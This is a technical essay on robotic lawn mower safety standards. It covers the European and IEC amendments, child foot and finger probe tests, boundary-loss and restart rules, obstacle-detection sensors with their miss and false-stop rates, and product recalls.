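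The mower must also have a disabling device, which keeps it from operating while someone cleans it or changes a blade. The device can be a removable key or a battery that the owner can take out without tools, provided that each pack weighs no more than 5 kg. With the device removed, the mower may still display error messages or send data, which does not count as operating under A3.

### When the mower loses its boundary

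If a mower loses the signal it needs to recognise its working area, A3 allows it to travel no more than 1 m, or to move about without ending up more than 1 m from where it lost the signal. The second option lets it turn on the spot to look for the signal. The blades must stop completely within 5 seconds of the loss.

At 0.5 m/s, the mower covers its permitted 1 m in 2 seconds. If it drives straight on and halts, its blades may turn for another 3 seconds. The order differs from the rule for a bump because a lost signal does not mean that anybody is nearby, and satellite reception can drop out briefly under a tree. The rule gives the mower a few seconds to recover the signal and limits how far it can stray in the meantime.

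Here, as with the old lever, the standard requires the machine to stop when a signal is missing. An engineer can send a continuous signal through a wire and treat its loss as danger, but people in gardens give off no such signal. A mower that stopped whenever it could not confirm that the lawn was empty would need a sensor good enough to confirm it.

The wording is open to some interpretation for newer machines. The limits apply when the mower loses a signal that it "requires" to recognise the working area. A mower that navigates by satellite but can also use cameras might keep going after losing satellite reception, on the reading that it did not need that signal at the time. That reading would be fair if the cameras do keep the mower within its boundary.

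A3 also covers mowers that someone has put down in the wrong place. A mower outside its working area must not operate more than 1 m from the boundary unless a person is steering it with the manual controller.

### When the electronics fail

When a mower relies on an electronic circuit to meet one of these limits, the laboratory repeats the test with faults in the circuit. It introduces, one at a time, the seven types of fault listed as (a) to (g) in the general part of the standard. Faults in tests like these are usually an open or short circuit in a single component. If the circuit is programmable, the laboratory also checks that the software has measures to control a listed set of errors.

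When a mower with a fault loses its boundary signal, the distance and time limits double, to 2 m and 10 seconds. The blades may also take twice as long to stop, or may still be turning after that doubled time if they have almost no energy left (at most 0.1 J of rotational energy). The formula in A3 is E = ½Iω², where I is the blades' moment of inertia and ω is their angular speed.

For example, a 200 g blade disc with a radius of 7 cm has a moment of inertia of about 0.0005 kg·m². At 3,500 revolutions per minute it carries about 33 J, over twenty times the energy of the whole 12 kg mower moving at 0.5 m/s. The disc has to slow to about 190 revolutions per minute, or roughly 5% of its working speed, before its energy falls to 0.1 J.

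To test the manual stop, the laboratory also exposes the mower to electromagnetic disturbances. The scope clause excludes EMC hazards, but the committee evidently did not mean to exclude this one, because a stop button that a burst of radio interference could disable would be a mechanical danger.

Testing one fault at a time keeps the work manageable, but it can miss the danger of a fault that goes unnoticed for months until a second one occurs. If one of a mower's two lift sensors fails with no visible sign, the mower still passes the single-fault test because the other sensor works, and the owner may not find out until that one fails too. Software that regularly checks the sensors can catch some of these failures.

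### Starting again

A mower that has stopped safely can still injure someone if it starts again while a hand is under it. Under A3, the blades must not start until someone has reset the machine by hand, the machine has completed a set start-up procedure, or a person is operating it with a manual controller. In its clauses, the IEC calls the start-up procedure an "indication", so the procedure presumably warns anyone nearby that the blades are about to turn.

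The conditions get stricter as the reason for stopping gets more serious. Some entries in the table come from IEC's amendments, and A3 may word the equivalent rules differently.

| Reason for the stop | What must happen before the blades turn again | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Contact that clears within 10 seconds of the machine stopping | Start-up indication | IEC 2021, European draft of 2023 |
| Contact that lasts longer than that | Full restart procedure | IEC 2021, European draft of 2023 |
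| Boundary signal lost and regained | Start-up indication | A3 |
| Manual stop | Two separate actions, a code of at least four characters, or several keystrokes in response to prompts | A3 |
| Machine turned upside down | Someone sets it upright, then full restart procedure | IEC 2020 |
| Fault that delayed the blade stop | Manual restart, which the machine allows only once | A3 |
| Fault that left the blades turning slowly, and a repeat test that also misses the normal limit | Repair by qualified service staff | A3 |

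The rules for restarting a mower after a manual stop resemble the American requirement for a further, separate action to restart a blade. A child who presses the stop button cannot restart the mower by pressing it again. The code also makes it harder for a passer-by to restart a machine that its owner has stopped.

An automatic restart is riskier because it relies on the same sensors that detected the danger to determine that the danger has passed. The old Husqvarna manual describes a mower that tries to restart about 20 seconds after someone puts it back on the ground. This is convenient for an owner who has lifted it off a root, but the mower could start while the owner is still brushing grass off the wheels. Under the newer IEC clause, a mower may restart its blades by itself after a bump only if the sensor cleared within 10 seconds, and only after the start-up indication.

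### How a laboratory applied the rules to one mower

TÜV Rheinland's *Test Report* (2023) shows how these requirements apply to a family of small mowers that the Chinese manufacturer SUMEC sells under the Yard Force brand. The mowers run on 20 volts and cut a strip 16 cm wide with three pivoting blades that spin at 3,500 revolutions per minute. They operate only in automatic mode, and a key serves as the disabling device.

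TÜV Rheinland had tested earlier models in 2020 and again in January 2022, when it added A3 to the list of requirements. The manufacturer then introduced versions with a different control panel and some changes to the casing. The laboratory checked the construction of these versions and repeated the manual stop test and the obstruction sensor test on one model. It relied on the earlier reports for the rest.

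The choice was sensible because a new panel could change how the stop button works, and a new casing could change how a bump reaches the sensor. On a mower whose whole body is the bumper, even a restyled shell can affect safety. A separate 24-page evaluation covered the software in the control unit.

The new models passed. According to the report, TÜV Rheinland knew of no increase in accidents with these products, but the report does not describe how anyone would have counted accidents. The results apply only to the sample the laboratory tested, which was a complete and undamaged machine. After several summers outdoors, a mower with stiff mountings and dried grass packed under its casing may respond quite differently to contact with a leg.

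## Testing whether a foot can reach the blade

If no sensor detects a foot, or while the blades are still slowing down, only the casing keeps the foot away from them. IEC's 2020 amendment requires the casing to prevent feet from accidentally reaching the blades, "so far as reasonably practicable". Laboratories check this with three probes shaped like the feet of an adult, a standing child and a kneeling child. They push the adult and standing-child probes under a stationary mower, and place the kneeling-child probe in the path of a moving mower with its blades turning.

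### Pushing a foot under a stationary mower

For the adult test, a technician puts the mower on a hard, flat surface with its wheels on the ground and its guards in place. The technician sets the blades in the position where a foot can reach them most easily. On some mowers, blade height depends on blade speed, so the technician has to test both extremes.

The technician pushes the probe towards the blades from outside the casing, repeating this all the way around the machine. The probe's sole starts horizontal, at any height above the ground, and the technician then tilts it by up to 15° forwards or backwards. On a foot 15 cm long, that raises one end about 4 cm above the other. The mower fails if the probe enters the space the blades sweep through. Otherwise, each push ends when the horizontal force reaches 20 newtons (about the weight of 2 kg) or when the casing lifts or shifts. Wheels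 and frame parts can count as casing, so a designer may rely on a wheel to block a foot.

The force is close to the 17.8 newtons of the American test for walk-behind mowers, which need only cover the rear.

The standing-child test follows the same procedure with a different probe, because a child's toes can fit under an edge that would stop an adult's shoe. The adult probe is still useful because a longer foot can reach further under the casing before the ankle meets the edge.

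Both tests show whether a foot fits through a gap, but they reveal little about what happens when the mower drives onto the foot. A 12 kg mower with good grip can push with up to about 118 N, and that force may make the casing bend or ride up in a way that a 20 N push would not show.

The push also ends as soon as the casing lifts or shifts, even if the force has reached only 5 N. This may happen early in the push on a mower whose whole body moves on flexible mountings. The committee presumably expected the lift sensor or obstruction sensor to take over then, but neither of these tests checks that it does.

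### Driving a mower at a kneeling child's foot

A kneeling child's feet are close to the ground, with the toes pointing backward. A mower approaching from behind reaches the toes first, and the child may not see it coming. The casing can also ride up on the foot, which a stationary test would not show.

The laboratory tests a moving mower on coconut matting, using a surface based on the one for the thrown-object test and large enough for the mower to reach its top speed. The mower runs in automatic mode with its blades turning. A technician places the foot probe in its path, toe towards the machine, and leaves it there until the mower has moved completely away or has stopped and needs a manual reset, or until 20 seconds have passed. The mower fails if the probe touches a blade that is still turning.

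A mower can pass if its casing keeps the foot out, its obstruction sensor makes it turn away, or its lift sensor stops the blades before they reach the foot. Counting any of these defences makes the test much closer to a real accident. The 20 seconds are also long enough to cover most of what the mower should do while it stays in contact with somebody, up to shutting down its wheels.

The test places the foot in up to ten positions around the machine, some in line with a driven wheel or an undriven support such as a castor, and others in the gaps between them. Position matters because a wheel may roll onto the foot and lift one side of the casing, while a gap may let the foot slide underneath without lifting anything. IEC illustrates the positions for a mower with two undriven supports and for one with a single front support, as a guide for other layouts. The laboratory skips any position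 that the mower cannot drive towards in automatic mode.

### Why the sole, the mat and the grip on the probe matter

The amendment requires the sole of the kneeling-child probe to be 3 mm thick, give or take 0.5 mm, with a nominal hardness of 70 on the Shore A scale, roughly that of a car tyre's tread. The sole must also be free from dust and grease. Before the tests, the laboratory checks that the sole's coefficient of sliding friction against the same material is between 0.54 and 0.66.

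Friction affects whether the casing climbs onto the foot or stops against it. Suppose the front edge of the casing presses down on the sole with a weight W, and the sole slopes upwards at an angle θ. To slide up the slope, the mower must push horizontally with a force of

F = W tan(θ + φ)

where φ is the angle whose tangent is the coefficient of friction. For a weight of 40 N and a slope of 30°, the results are as follows.

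| Coefficient of friction | Push needed to climb |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 35 N |
| 0.54 | 65 N |
| 0.6 | 72 N |
| 0.66 | 80 N |
| 1.0 | 149 N |

A 12 kg mower could easily climb a sole with a friction coefficient of 0.2, but not one with a coefficient of 1.0, because its wheels would slip first. Two laboratories using different soles could therefore get opposite results from the same mower. The permitted range narrows the difference in this example to 15 N. Some variation remains because the casing is usually hard plastic, and its friction against the sole may differ from the sole's friction against its own material.

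The test uses coconut matting because it gives the wheels grip, as turf does. On a polished floor, they might slip before the mower pushed hard enough to climb. Matting is also much easier to keep consistent between tests than a living lawn.

The technician must also hold the probe as still as possible when the mower hits it. IEC notes that a spike on the probe's knee helps. A loose probe might slide along in front of the casing, where the blades would never reach it, and the result would depend on the probe's weight.

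Holding the probe makes the test stricter in this respect but more lenient in another, because a firmly held foot is more likely to trigger the obstruction sensor. A relaxed leg stretched out to one side might resist with only 10 or 15 N of force. A mower with a stiff bumper could therefore stop for the probe but push the leg along, as it could a hedgehog.

### When the child tests arrived, and why

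The 2015 European standard had one foot-probe test and a finger probe, as the list of figures in BSI's edition shows. Its first amendment, A1, added the probe for a standing child. CENELEC approved the amendment in August 2017 and published it in January 2018. The IEC added its own standing-child test in the second edition of its standard in December 2017.

The kneeling-child test followed two years later. CENELEC approved it in September 2019 and published it in January 2020 as the second amendment, A2. The IEC published its version that February. CENELEC approved each child test before the IEC published its own, although Europe took years to adopt some of the IEC's other changes. The two static tests are worded almost identically in A2 and the IEC amendment, so the committees evidently worked closely together.

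Neither committee has explained publicly what prompted the tests. CENELEC's foreword to A1 gives its purpose as "an extra foot probe test for children". The foreword to A2 has only a similar sentence about a kneeling child. IEC lists the standing-child test among the technical changes in its 2017 edition without giving a reason. None of these texts mentions an accident, a complaint or a study.

A1 does contain another indication that the committee was thinking about children. CENELEC uses it to require warning signs where mowers work in public areas, telling people to keep away from the machine and supervise children. This requirement is as consistent with a general concern for children as with a response to a particular injury.

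A consumer test might look like the cause of the kneeling-child amendment. The Star (2018), a Malaysian newspaper, carried a report by the news agency dpa on eight robotic mowers tested by the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest. The testers simulated accidents with artificial feet and fingers. All eight recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two did not stop for a crawling child and drove over the dummy feet.

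The report appeared in May 2018, nine months after CENELEC approved the standing-child test, so it cannot have prompted that test. Sixteen months after the report, CENELEC approved the kneeling-child test, which addressed much the same gap the report had exposed. The committee may have acted on the report, but it may also have started work earlier, or responded to injuries or to manufacturers' own trials.

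The consumer test is evidence that the kneeling-child test was needed, because it showed that a mower could recognise a standing child and still drive over the feet of a child on the ground. It covered only eight mowers, so it provides little evidence of how common the problem was. Stiftung Warentest also used its own dummies, so the two mowers that failed might have passed the committee's test.

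### The waiting time built into each revision

A new test does not apply to every mower as soon as it is published. Each European amendment sets a deadline for national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards, and the older version can remain in use alongside the new one until then. The IEC's advice to wait at least 36 months sets an earliest date instead.

| Test | Text | Published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
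| Standing child | A1 | January 2018 | Old version withdrawn by 12 January 2020 |
| Standing child | IEC, second edition | December 2017 | National use advised from December 2020 |
| Kneeling child | A2 | January 2020 | Old version withdrawn by 27 September 2022 |
| Kneeling child | IEC, first amendment | February 2020 | National use advised from February 2023 |

Europe moved faster than the IEC recommended, by about 11 months for the standing-child test and 5 months for the kneeling-child test. Still, exactly three years passed between CENELEC's approval of the kneeling-child test and the withdrawal of the version of the standard without it. Manufacturers could release mowers under the older version for nearly all of the 2020, 2021 and 2022 mowing seasons.

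A1 came out in January 2018, but the EU did not cite it in the Official Journal until March 2019, according to its catalogue entry. In the third amendment, A3, CENELEC repeated the instructions for the adult and standing-child foot probes almost word for word, and again allowed three years from approval to withdrawal.

There are good reasons to delay a new rule. A manufacturer may need new moulds for a casing with a lower edge or blades set further in, and then has to check that the mower still cuts properly. Laboratories have to build the new probes and mats. Applying the rule immediately could also take mowers off sale that are safer than the old ones already in people's gardens.

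Some of the industry was ready early. The European Garden Machinery Federation (EGMF)'s *Leitfaden zur Konformitätsbewertung*, a guide that helps authorities check whether mowers comply, already referred to A2 in February 2021, 19 months before the deadline. However, the guide is only advisory and does not show how many mowers on sale at the time would have passed.

Mowers that people already own are a longer-lasting problem. The European standard does not apply to machines made before its publication, so adding a test does not require anyone to modify or recall older mowers. A mower bought in 2019 may still be in use even though no laboratory ever tested whether its blade could reach a kneeling child's foot.

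### Fingers and hands

Laboratories also use two artificial fingers. IEC's amendment specifies a metal probe with two joints, which the technician locks straight or replaces with a solid piece. The probe resembles the standard test finger for electrical equipment, which is about 12 mm thick and 80 mm long, but has a round plate 50 mm across where the finger would join the hand. The technician holds it horizontally and pushes it under the casing as far as the casing's shape allows. Another part of the test uses a smaller finger on an extension handle, with joints that are free to bend.

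The round plate is a weak point if it works as the drawing's caption suggests. If the gap under the casing is less than 50 mm high, the plate hits the edge and the finger goes no further than about 80 mm. But a toddler's hand flat on the ground is only about 20 mm thick, so it could slide through a gap of 30 or 40 mm, followed by the wrist and forearm, and reach well beyond 80 mm.

The Star's *Cutting edge robot mowers won't stop for toddler fingers, tests show* (2022) describes consumer tests of another eight models, in which mowers mangled dummies' fingers. The testers concluded that a mower would more than likely injure a toddler severely if it hit the child's arm, hand or fingers.

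The article appeared in March 2022, six months before the deadline for the kneeling-child test, so it does not show that mowers that had passed it were unsafe. That test would not have directly addressed the problem anyway, because a hand is flatter than a foot and a child may reach out to touch the mower. The European standard already included the finger probe in 2015. If these mowers had passed the finger test, it did not represent how a toddler's hand meets a moving machine.

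### How much a pass proves

The two stationary tests give fairly strong evidence, but only about the conditions tested. A rigid casing that keeps out a child's foot of a given size at 20 N on flat ground will almost certainly do so again, so there is little need to repeat the test. The tests are weaker evidence of what happens on a real lawn. Where the edge of the casing passes over a hollow 3 cm deep, the gap beneath it grows by 3 cm, which may be enough to let in a foot that did not fit in the laboratory.

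The kneeling-child test covers a more realistic event but gives less certainty, because the result depends on sensors, software and how the casing lands on the foot. The clause requires only one run in each of the ten positions. A mower with a one-in-ten chance of cutting the foot in each run would still pass all ten about 35% of the time. If the runs are treated as independent, passing all ten rules out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since a mower with a badly placed sensor tends to fail in the same position every time, but the test is still much better at catching consistent faults than occasional ones.

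The probe stays still with its toe pointing at the mower in all ten positions, which vary the part of the machine that meets it. Real feet can also lie sideways or move. A child may step backwards into the mower, try to kick it or pull a foot away at an angle, and the mower may be turning when it reaches the foot.

The tests also leave out many common postures. No probe represents a sleeping adult, or a child who is sitting with outstretched legs, lying on the grass or crawling hands first towards the mower. The probes represent only human feet and fingers, so they give no direct evidence about a face or long hair at ground level. They don't represent animals either, although researchers have proposed a separate safety test for hedgehogs (University of Oxford, 2024).

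Surprisingly for a garden machine, the test leaves out bare feet. The kneeling-child probe has a rubber sole, so it behaves more like a foot in a shoe. Wet skin may be more slippery than the rubber, and bare toes can spread or bend under the edge of the casing. Wet grass may also make the mower's wheels slip as it backs away.

The European committee could not have built a probe for every posture, and the two it added for children cover serious and foreseeable accidents. But A2 also added a note that could give manufacturers too much confidence. CENELEC wrote that any requirement of the Machinery Directive missing from the standard's own table is "deemed to be not applicable", because the hazard is either irrelevant or needs no specific action by the designer. The note doesn't concern body parts or postures, but a manufacturer could easily read it as a reason to design only for the probes.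 A mower designed that way may still have a gap big enough for a toddler's hand.

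## Detecting a person before contact

If a mower stops before it touches anyone, its safety does not depend on the shape of its casing or on how firmly a leg resists a bumper. Many newer mowers have sensors that detect obstacles at a distance, but these can fail in ways a bumper does not, such as missing a child in long grass or stopping for the grass itself.

### How the sensors work

An ultrasonic sensor sends out pulses of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo. Sound travels about 343 m per second, so the echo from an object 1 m away returns in about 6 milliseconds. The sensor works in the dark but needs a clear echo. According to Texas Instruments' *Small obstacle detection for robot lawn mowers using TI mmWave radar* (2022), ultrasonic sensors on mowers are weak at detecting small objects such as pinecones, moving ones such as hedgehogs and crawling children, and plants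 that absorb or deflect sound. Texas Instruments sells radar chips that compete with ultrasonic sensors, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out these weaknesses.

Radar does the same with radio waves. *Radar detection and limitations*, a page in a Volvo car manual, explains that radar measures an object's distance and motion and works equally well in sunshine and complete darkness. Lidar uses laser light. Its narrow beams can trace an object's outline, but a tuft of grass in front of the object blocks them.

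A camera records enough detail to tell a child from a flowerpot, but a single camera does not measure distance. Software has to estimate it, for instance from the point where a person's feet meet the ground. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, compared three ways of estimating distance on video of pedestrians. The best had a typical error of 0.5 to 0.6 m, and one that relied on assumed body proportions was off by 1.4 to 1.7 m. The videos showed whole street scenes from above, and errors should be smaller at the short distances relevant to a mower.

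### Detecting an object and recognising a person

To recognise a person, a machine has to identify what is in its way as well as detect that something is there. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes both tasks for an orchard vehicle with lidar. For general obstacle detection, software could group the lidar points into objects and check whether any were close to the vehicle's path. To detect pedestrians, it also had to classify each object. This was hard even for the human who labelled the examples, who struggled to recognise people standing more than 6 m from the lidar.

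Simple detection is enough for a mower most of the time, because it should turn away from almost any solid object. Recognizing the object helps it decide how much room to leave. According to Husqvarna's *Object detection and avoidance with AI vision technology*, some of the company's camera mowers sort objects into two classes. They stay farther from people, animals and water hoses, and go closer to toys, furniture and flowerpots to leave less grass uncut. Other models keep the same distance from everything.

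The important design choice is how the mower treats an object that its software misidentifies. If a mower of the first kind mistakes a crouching child for a toy, it should still avoid the child, though by a smaller distance. A mower that ignored everything it did not recognise would drive into the child.

### The cylinder in the European standard

The European standard already gives non-contact sensors a limited role. CENELEC's amendment A3 lets a manufacturer rely on an "additional non-contact sensor" to slow the mower before it hits something, but the mower still needs its ordinary obstruction sensor. In the earlier example, a 12 kg mower with a rigid casing had to slow from 0.5 to about 0.3 m/s to stay within the limit on impact force.

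The additional sensor counts only if it responds to an upright, rigid, non-metallic cylinder 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm high. The cylinder must match the background in colour or shade and be at the same temperature as the surrounding air.

Under these conditions, a heat sensor that looks for warm bodies would fail, as would a metal detector or a camera that relies on a dark shape standing out against a light lawn. A camera trained only to find people would also fail, because the cylinder does not look like a person. Radar has to work without the strong reflection that metal gives. The committee chose a target that tests whether the sensor can detect an object at all.

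On the whole, the test object is harder to detect than a person, who is usually warmer than the lawn and a different colour. But it is easier to detect by ultrasound, because its hard plastic surface returns a better echo than a woollen jumper or a cat's fur.

The cylinder's height is a more serious weakness. At 40 cm, it reaches roughly to an adult's knee, so it is a fair substitute for a standing leg. A toddler lying on the grass is much lower, and a hand flat on the ground is only about 2 cm high.

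Suppose a sensor sits 20 cm above the ground and the lower edge of its field of view points 10° below the horizontal. The cylinder is taller than the sensor, so part of it stays in view until the mower touches it. The hand drops out of view when it is still about 1 m away. Software can keep track of the hand after that, but only if it detected the hand from further away, when it looked smaller and had more grass in front of it. A test with the cylinder does not check whether the mower can detect the hand that early or keep track of it once it is out of view.

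A3 also does not specify the distance at which the sensor must respond. The force test checks this indirectly, because the mower must have slowed by the time it hits the measuring plate. But in that test the sensor faces the plate and its mounting, which may be easier to detect than the cylinder.

### A sensor in place of the bumper

The draft fourth amendment, A4, would allow a mower to use only a non-contact sensor to detect obstructions. Its definition of an obstruction sensor covers devices that work without contact, and CENELEC's testing clause lets manufacturers either measure the force of the bump, as before, or show that the mower never touches a second, smaller cylinder.

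This target is 25 mm in diameter and 145 to 150 mm high, about as thick as a broom handle and little more than a third as tall as the first. Its material, shade and temperature must meet the same conditions. It is a much better test for low objects, and the requirement is stricter because the mower has to avoid the target, not just respond to it. In the example above, a 15 cm target would drop out of view at about 28 cm. A hand or a sleeping kitten is lower still, so a sensor could pass the test and still miss both.

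If a mower with a bumper fails to detect a foot, it still bumps into it, which triggers a command to stop. The drawback of the new option is that a mower that uses it could omit the bumper, and an undetected foot would then trigger nothing until the casing rode up far enough to operate the lift sensor. The kneeling-child test would still reject some of these mowers, since a machine fails if its turning blades touch the artificial foot.

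The laboratory would repeat the avoidance test with electronic faults, one at a time. But a working sensor can still miss something because of rain, low sun or mud on the lens, and the clause does not include these conditions. It specifies a level test surface but not the number of approaches to the cylinder, so the laboratory may decide that the "shall not be possible" requirement is met after a handful of successful runs.

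### Whether any rule requires detection before contact

The catalogues do not show that the Europeans have adopted A4. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/FprA4:2026* (2026) lists no step after 16 January 2026, when a final draft was sent to be prepared for a vote, so the July publication date it gives was probably only a plan.

The international standard has included this as an option, not a requirement, since November 2021, when IEC published the clause that A4 copies. A mower that detects people only by bumping into them can satisfy A3, the IEC text and the draft A4, as long as it bumps them gently enough and then stops and turns away in time.

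EU law may soon require more than a bumper, which detects only what it touches and so may not meet the new Machinery Regulation's duty to detect people and domestic animals nearby. Another provision, in the Council of the European Union (2023) text, covers batteries that charge automatically and lists "contact or collision" with a person among the risks to prevent while a machine drives itself to its charging station. Under that provision, contact is itself a hazard, whereas A3 allows a mower with its blades off to travel up to twice its own length without sensing obstructions.

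CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm machinery industry, points out that manufacturers will have no grace period when the Regulation replaces the old Directive. This would apply to makers of garden mowers if the Regulation covers them.

### Sensors that the manufacturer does not call a safety feature

For now, manufacturers sell non-contact sensors mainly as a convenience. Husqvarna's *Object avoidance with radar or ultrasonic sensors in Automower® robotic lawn mowers* describes sensors that help a mower avoid stoppages, damage to objects and harm to wildlife, but states that object avoidance "is not a safety feature". The sensors may miss small objects, flat objects and objects in tall grass, and may react to tall grass and dandelions. Husqvarna suggests that owners with such lawns switch the feature off temporarily. The page gives the same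 limitations for radar and ultrasound, which suggests that switching between them does not solve the problem of long grass.

The feature also turns off within 1.2 m of the boundary so that the mower can cut up to the edge. That strip makes up 42% of a square lawn 10 m across and 23% of one 20 m across. Children and pets usually come onto a lawn from its edge, so the sensors are off where many of them would first encounter the mower.

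Husqvarna can let these sensors shut down near the boundary because the standard does not depend on them. A3 requires the obstruction sensor to work in all operating positions, so a different sensor, presumably one that detects contact, has to meet that requirement.

Husqvarna's marketing piece *We have given lawn care a new set of eyes* says infrared lighting lets the company's best cameras detect animals in the dark. But Husqvarna's help page for its cameras says three of its camera-equipped mowers, the Aspire R6V, 308V and 312V, run without vision at night and may hit things they would avoid by day.

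On the more advanced models, the owner can choose whether the mower pauses until the view is clear or keeps mowing when rain or dirt obscures the lens. Pausing works like the lever on a walk-behind mower, where the loss of a signal stops the machine. If the owner chooses to keep mowing, the mower runs without a clear camera view to detect people or animals in its path.

### How far ahead the sensor has to reach

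A sensor prevents contact only if it responds while the mower still has room to stop. The distance the mower needs is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay between the object coming into range and the start of braking, and a is the rate at which the mower slows down.

A mower moving at 0.5 m/s might have a camera that captures ten images a second. If the software waits for two images, spends 0.1 seconds processing them and needs another 0.1 seconds to act on the drive, the delay is about 0.4 seconds, during which the mower covers 20 cm. Braking at 2 m/s² adds 6 cm, for a total of 26 cm. If wet grass halves the deceleration, the total rises to 33 cm.

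Most of the stopping distance comes from the delay. Halving the delay would shorten the distance by 10 cm, while doubling the braking force would shorten it by only 3 cm.

A person walking towards the mower also shortens the gap. The last column of the table assumes a toddler approaching at a steady 1 m/s.

| Mower speed | Travel during the delay | Braking distance | Range needed, person still | Range needed, toddler approaching |
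|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 12 cm | 2 cm | 14 cm | 69 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 20 cm | 6 cm | 26 cm | 91 cm |
| 0.7 m/s | 28 cm | 12 cm | 40 cm | 115 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 40 cm | 25 cm | 65 cm | 155 cm |

With enough detection range, the mower will have stopped moving across the lawn by the time the toddler reaches it, but its blades may still be turning. The standards do not require the blades to stop until the obstruction sensor has been active for 3 seconds.

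The calculation also applies only when the person is in the sensor's field of view. Husqvarna's radar and ultrasonic sensors scan the area in front of the mower, so they may miss someone who approaches from the side, particularly as the mower turns. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) describes an earlier hazard analysis of a robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light. The riskiest case was a person approaching undetected from the side while the robot moved between rows.

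### Missed people and false stops

Recognition software usually gives each possible person a score, and the designer sets a threshold above which the mower reacts. A lower threshold misses fewer people but interrupts mowing more often for harmless objects such as pinecones.

False stops add up quickly because the lawn is empty nearly all the time. A mower that works three hours a day and processes ten images a second will process 108,000 images a day. If the software mistakenly detects a person in one image out of a thousand, the mower makes 108 false stops a day. If the mower stops only after two such images in a row, and the errors are independent, false stops fall to about one every nine days.

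The same precaution makes the software more likely to miss real people. Suppose it detects a person in 43% of images. Over one second, or ten images, the chance of missing the person is 0.4% if one detection is enough, but about 24% if the software needs two in a row.

The software's errors in successive images are not independent. A child half hidden by a shrub is still half hidden a tenth of a second later, and a garden gnome that looks like a child does so in every image. Waiting for a second image to confirm a detection therefore prevents fewer false stops than this arithmetic suggests, and checking a second image also finds fewer of the people missed in the first.

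Taiwo and Ekechi ran YOLOv8m-Pose, a general-purpose person detector, on public street video in which people had marked each pedestrian's position by hand. The detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in another. In a brief trial on a third scene, filmed from almost directly overhead, it found 9%.

They then placed imaginary, stationary robots around the two main scenes and worked out when each should have stopped because a person was within 0.5 m. They compared three stopping rules. The first used the person's sideways distance from the robot, as the camera saw it, and ignored depth. The second used the estimated distance across the ground. The third subtracted a safety margin of twice the estimated error from that distance.

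| Rule | First scene: danger missed | First scene: time stopped needlessly | Second scene: danger missed | Second scene: time stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance only | 13.0% | 20.6% | 51.2% | 14.6% |
| Estimated distance | 40.6% | 1.1% | 71.4% | 1.1% |
| Estimated distance with margin | 15.1% | 11.7% | 46.7% | 14.0% |

The sideways rule is cautious because a person's sideways distance can never be greater than the true distance. With perfect information, the rule never misses anyone who is too close, but it also stops the robot for people who are far ahead of or behind it and in line with it. When Taiwo and Ekechi gave the rule the hand-marked positions, it missed no danger, but only 6% to 32% of its stops were justified, depending on the scene and the distance threshold.

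The margin is the better compromise here. In the first scene it missed slightly more danger than the sideways rule but nearly halved the needless stopping, and in the second it improved on both. But no rule made the second scene safe, because the detector missed most of the people in it, and adjusting the stopping distance cannot make up for that.

These percentages do not apply directly to mowers, because the street cameras looked down from a height at small, distant figures, while a mower's camera looks along the ground at somebody close by. The person fills more of the image, which should help, but the camera may capture only the person's shoes, which many training photographs would not show alone. A detector trained on images from mowers would probably do much better than YOLOv8m-Pose did with the street cameras.

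Vegetation causes the opposite error, in which a detector reports a person who isn't there. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that search for whatever a user names, using forest photographs with no people in them. At a fairly low score threshold, a detector called GLIP reported about 21 people per image, and at least one in every image. Some detectors gave high scores to small objects on the forest floor. Another detector, OWLv2, reported no people until the researchers adapted it to the forest, after which it reported a few.

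A rescue team can send someone to check a false alarm, but a mower with GLIP's error rate would stop too often to cut any grass. The standards do not limit false stops, so a sensor that reacted to everything would pass both cylinder tests. Manufacturers still have a reason to limit them, because owners will switch off a feature that leaves patches of lawn uncut. Husqvarna's pages give no detection rate or false-stop rate for any of its sensors, so a buyer cannot tell how the company has balanced detection against false stops.

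## Checking the tests against recorded injuries

If the laboratory tests work, mowers that pass them should rarely cut anybody in a garden. Checking this requires injury records that show which machine was involved, how old it was and what the person was doing. The American regulator had a national estimate of blade injuries when it wrote the 1979 rule for walk-behind mowers, but there seems to be no comparable estimate for robotic mowers. The evidence about people therefore comes mostly from recalls and consumer tests. For hedgehogs, there is an experiment in which biologists ran 18 models of mower into dead animals.

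### Injuries and recalls

Case reports of people hurt by robotic mowers are hard to find in the medical literature. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* (Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues, 2023) lists "backover", "passenger" and "rides" among its keywords, which fit ride-on mowers. A hospital record that mentions only a "lawn mower" also wouldn't show whether the machine was a robot.

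The lack of reports is still some evidence that amputations are not frequent. *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen* (Ebner, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), a motion by Green members of the German parliament, puts sales at 110,000 robotic mowers between January and April 2025, 45% more than in the same months of 2024. With so many in use, frequent amputations would probably have reached the medical journals, though a cut finger that needed three stitches probably would not have.

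CPSC (2008) announced the recall of about 530 LawnBott robotic mowers, made by the Italian company Zucchetti Centro Sistemi and sold by American dealers from January 2006 to December 2007. The blades kept turning when somebody lifted the mower, and a gap at the side could let a foot past the shield. One customer lifted a mower and suffered minor cuts. The importer offered to repair the machines.

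Both were design faults. The customer lifted a mower while its blades were turning, but this is easy to foresee, and CPSC treated the turning blades as the hazard. The current European rules on lift sensors and foot probes address both faults, but the American test for walk-behind mowers might have missed the gap at the side.

Dealers sold these mowers more than four years before the first international standard for robotic mowers appeared. The recall is good evidence that the later rules address real faults, but it doesn't show that the rules have fixed them.

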